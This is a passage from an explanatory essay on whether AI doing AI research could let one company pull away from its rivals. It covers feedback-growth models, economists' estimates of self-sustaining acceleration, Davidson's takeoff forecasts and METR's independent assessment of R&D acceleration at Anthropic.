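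ChinaTalk is more hopeful that the United States could slow down without falling behind. Limits on computing power would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American methods and models to learn from. This argument is weaker for close domestic rivals than for distant followers, since Google or Anthropic could use their own research to pass OpenAI if it paused.

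### What past leads can tell us

So far, the record fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Rivals have copied methods, hired each other's staff and bought from the same suppliers, and no company has kept a large public lead since GPT-4. The record also fits Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse system will exist before a better one. The slightly worse system has often belonged to another company, which must be the case for his argument about gradual progress to imply many winners.

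It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main prediction, since the companies may all still be below his threshold for rapid self-improvement. A lead of the same length could also become much more valuable. By the formula given earlier, a seven-month lead makes the leader 1.5 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every 12 months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. The ratio would stay small only if rivals also learned to copy faster.

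There is little evidence yet on whether faster progress shortens the delay. The average open-weight delay on Epoch's index rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but these changes are no larger than the differences between ways of measuring the delay.

A lead of a few months may also be too short to use. The Cipher Brief argues that the American lead has almost no military value, because armed forces need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. This objection is strong while people still have to buy equipment, train soldiers and change plans, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no new factories or weapons.

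If one company started to pull away, its rivals should take six months or more to pass its models, up from two or three. But a company that expected to win might stop releasing its best models. Its rivals could then appear to catch up while falling further behind, and outsiders would need access to the unreleased models to notice.

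## Whether AI research by AI is strong enough to widen a lead

A company that keeps its best models private can use them in its own research. If the models speed up that research enough, the company will finish its next model sooner than its rivals finish theirs, and its lead will grow. Whether this happens depends on how much each gain in AI capability speeds up the next one, and on how much of the speed-up reaches the rivals.

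### When feedback widens a gap

Suppose a project's capability grows like this:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+*b*)

*A* is capability, *c* is a constant that sets the pace, and *b* is the strength of the feedback. A follower follows the same path as the leader three months later and copies nothing from it.

If *b* is 0, capability grows by the same percentage every year and the ratio between the two projects never changes. If *b* is above 0, the percentage rises as capability rises, so the leader is always growing faster than the follower. With *b* = 1, the equation gives infinite capability on a definite date. When the leader is *m* months from that date, it is (*m* + 3)/*m* times as capable as the follower:

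| Time until the leader's curve diverges | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| About 9 days | 11 |

If *b* is −0.5, capability grows only with the square of time. The leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower one year after the leader starts, and 1.1 times as capable after five years. The ratio keeps falling towards 1 even though the follower is still three months behind.

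Nothing real grows to infinity, so limits matter a great deal when *b* is positive. Suppose both projects' capability is capped at ten times what the leader had a year before the divergence date. The leader reaches this cap about five weeks before that date, when it is 3.5 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches it three months later, and the lead is gone unless the leader has used it in the meantime.

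### What makes *b* positive or negative

Most research on this question is about software, where *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency triples when a developer needs only a third as much computing power to get the same result.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed treatment, describes two ways in which better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery. First, past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new discoveries have mostly become harder to find, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers. On its own, this makes *b* negative. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% when both effects are combined, *b* is positive.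 The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would keep speeding up even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

Several bottlenecks could weaken the second route. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Without the computing power to run their experiments, a million AI researchers might not discover much more than a thousand would.

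Some tasks also still need people. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, reviewing it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60% of the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before.

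Training data could run short as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training data for mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. AI can't produce data in the same way for work that is hard to check.

Finally, some kinds of improvement have a limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely. AI would quickly improve the parts of the process it is good at, and progress would then slow until it learned to improve the others. During a spurt, *b* would be positive and a lead would widen, but the follower could close the gap once the leader's progress slowed.

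### Forecasts from 2023 and 2025

Davidson's three-year takeoff comes from a model he published in 2023, before AI agents wrote much code. The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every human job would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold each year. Part of that growth comes from investors paying for larger training runs, and more comes from AI as it takes over research on chips and software. The model assumes the whole world shares one stock of algorithms, so it can't forecast whether one developer would take the lead.

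By 2025, Davidson was at Forethought studying what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends mainly on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles research effort, *b* is positive when this number is above 1. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They also assumed that full automation would immediately make progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

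Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson thinks a thousandfold rise in capability within a year is possible. It also cites a study's estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. These estimates vary so widely that they are compatible with either a lead that hardly changes or one that rivals could not close.

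Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied in 2025 whether a shortage of computing power would stop such an explosion. They compared how AI companies had divided their budgets between researchers and computing power as prices changed. If a company can easily replace experiments with more thinking, AI researchers can carry on without more chips. Whitfill and Wu found evidence that companies can do this when they treated experiments of all sizes as equally useful. But when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found that researchers and computing power were hard to substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

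If experiments do have to grow, the advantage from automated research goes mostly to whoever owns the most computers. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite provides some evidence for this. It found that the efficiency of initial training had risen by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. A project that discovered better algorithms might then be unable to use them fully until it had built a bigger data centre, giving its rivals time to learn about them.

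### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also tried putting numbers on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and *b* is positive if the product is above 1:

- **Return to research:** how much faster algorithmic efficiency grows than research effort. They estimate that both have been tripling each year, which gives a value of 1.
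- **Capability from algorithms:** how much a rise in efficiency adds to an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The value is about 6.5.
- **Research from capability:** how much one more point on the index adds to a company's research effort. Almost nobody has measured this.

The product exceeds 1 only if the last quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

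To see whether that is realistic, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The economists therefore judged that feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they thought the loops were getting stronger.

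They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with these lower figures gives a much weaker loop:

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | Almost twice |
| 2 times | 4% | Between three and four times |
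| 1.4 times | 2% | About seven times |

The technology forecaster Ramez Naam expects AI to advance very rapidly, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he reached a conclusion similar to the one in the bottom row. He estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain would need far more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

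These estimates could easily be wrong in either direction. The threefold annual rise in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and an Epoch AI researcher has since estimated a tenfold rise. At that rate, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a fourfold productivity gain would exceed. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be above 30%.

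The missing quantity can also be estimated from a company's budget. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number for how far improving the AI can substitute for running more of it, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. For the product to reach 15%, a company would need to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows daily agent spending for the median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That rate would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days, but the rest of the budget includes enormous amounts of computing for experiments.

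AI agents may also have been picking the easiest problems. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low branches. The early gains are quick, but progress then depends on people again unless the agent becomes more capable.

METR tested AI models' research ability on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, enough to pay for about four percentage points of human progress. The agents made only small contributions. Work on one small program is poor evidence of how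 AI would perform across a whole laboratory's research, but this was one of the few tests to start after the easy gains had been made.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to get better at AI research soon. In an argument quoted by Noahpinion, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper with tentative extrapolations of this kind, which suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Automating longer projects would remove some human bottlenecks, but we can't work out from the forecast how much faster the next generation of AI would arrive.

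In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the most uncertain link is the one between more capable AI and faster algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about this link than most companies. Using an index it developed, it estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% share doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If Claude finished its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go 1.35 times as fast, but Claude also helps with work that people lead.

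The company also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A commenter on an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this need not mean eight times as much research. If engineers had spent half their time coding and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output. An eightfold rise suggests that they now write more code for each result. Another reader said his team could test many more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

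In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also said that people are generally bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. By then, METR was examining the same question from inside Anthropic, which didn't pay for the work. METR's team spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

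METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). By this estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

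METR's estimate may be consistent with Anthropic's. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still short of a doubling. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

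This weakens one of Naam's arguments, that progress showed no sign of speeding up. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

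But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that most of the tests have clear answers. The estimate also doesn't show that *b* is positive. AI could double the rate of progress once and then add nothing further, so that capability would grow steadily at the higher rate.

Some of METR's other findings suggest the feedback is getting stronger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By the economists' formula, a doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But these are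 informal self-reports, and people's work is only one part of research effort. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### One project or the whole field

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, Anthropic's lead will grow only if its rivals have sped up less. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The obvious interpretation is that Anthropic is pulling away. If Anthropic really were moving at 1.9 times the old rate and a rival at 1.4 times, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress, measured at the old rate, on the rival every year. The rival would need more than four months to cover that distance at its new speed, longer than most recent leads between American companies.

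METR offers two other explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. METR also had no comparable access to unreleased models at other companies. OpenAI's researchers have greatly increased their use of AI agents too, so a similar study there might also find an acceleration.

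Some of the speed-up can't stay private for long, because AI companies sell the tools that produce it. Once Anthropic releases a model, a rival's engineers may be able to use it or something similar. Anthropic's remaining advantage comes from models it hasn't released. For example, if a rival had a model as useful as Mythos 5, Anthropic's staff would, by their own account, be about twice as productive as the rival's, rather than 12 times.

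Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how a whole field can speed itself up when no single laboratory could. He defines a reproduction number as the extra research that a gain in AI ability makes possible, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. It has the same threshold of 1 as the *k* that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors.

Each laboratory has a number for what it gets back from its own gains, and another for what it gets from each rival's. For two identical laboratories, a gain that both have made grows if the two numbers add up to more than 1. A gain that only one has made also helps the other, so the lead grows only if the laboratory's own number is more than 1 higher than the number for transfer. Some invented values show the difference:

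| Return from own gains | Return from the rival's gains | Shared progress | The leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Grows (1.1) | Shrinks (0.1) |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | Grows (1.8) | Shrinks (0.8) |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | Grows (1.4) | Grows (1.2) |

The top row is close to Hanson's picture of an industry that takes off together, and the bottom row is closer to Yudkowsky's. In the middle row, the leader could sustain an intelligence explosion by itself, but its rival learns enough from it to catch up. Strong feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a single winner, and Cunningham and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish the bottom two rows.

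Burtsev also finds that fast progress is poor evidence of strong feedback, since a company can move quickly by spending more. Feedback also takes time, because a discovery has to go into a new model before that model can help with research. If the reproduction number is 2 and a new model takes four months to build, an advantage can double at most once every four months, whatever the company spends. A rival that learns of each discovery within a few weeks would have plenty of time to use it.

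Money may create a feedback loop that benefits rivals less, since they can't copy a data centre. A company with better AI earns more, buys more computers and uses them to improve its AI again. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen inside one company long before AI has much effect on the wider economy. But AI companies currently raise much of their money from investors betting on future profits, so a company that is behind can keep buying computers as long as investors think it has a chance.

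Better data could show which of these effects is strongest. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, what share of advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They also suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get, which would show how far one can replace the other.

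An outside evaluator would need to test several companies' unreleased models on the same day, and again a few months later, to separate one project's acceleration from the field's. A company could also have some of its teams work for a month with only the AI that rivals can use. The drop in their output would show how much of the speed-up is exclusive to that company. Evaluators would then need to track how long each improvement takes to reach rivals.

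Companies have good reasons not to release this information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its speed-up comes from methods that rivals could copy, and its advantage depends partly on keeping those methods secret.
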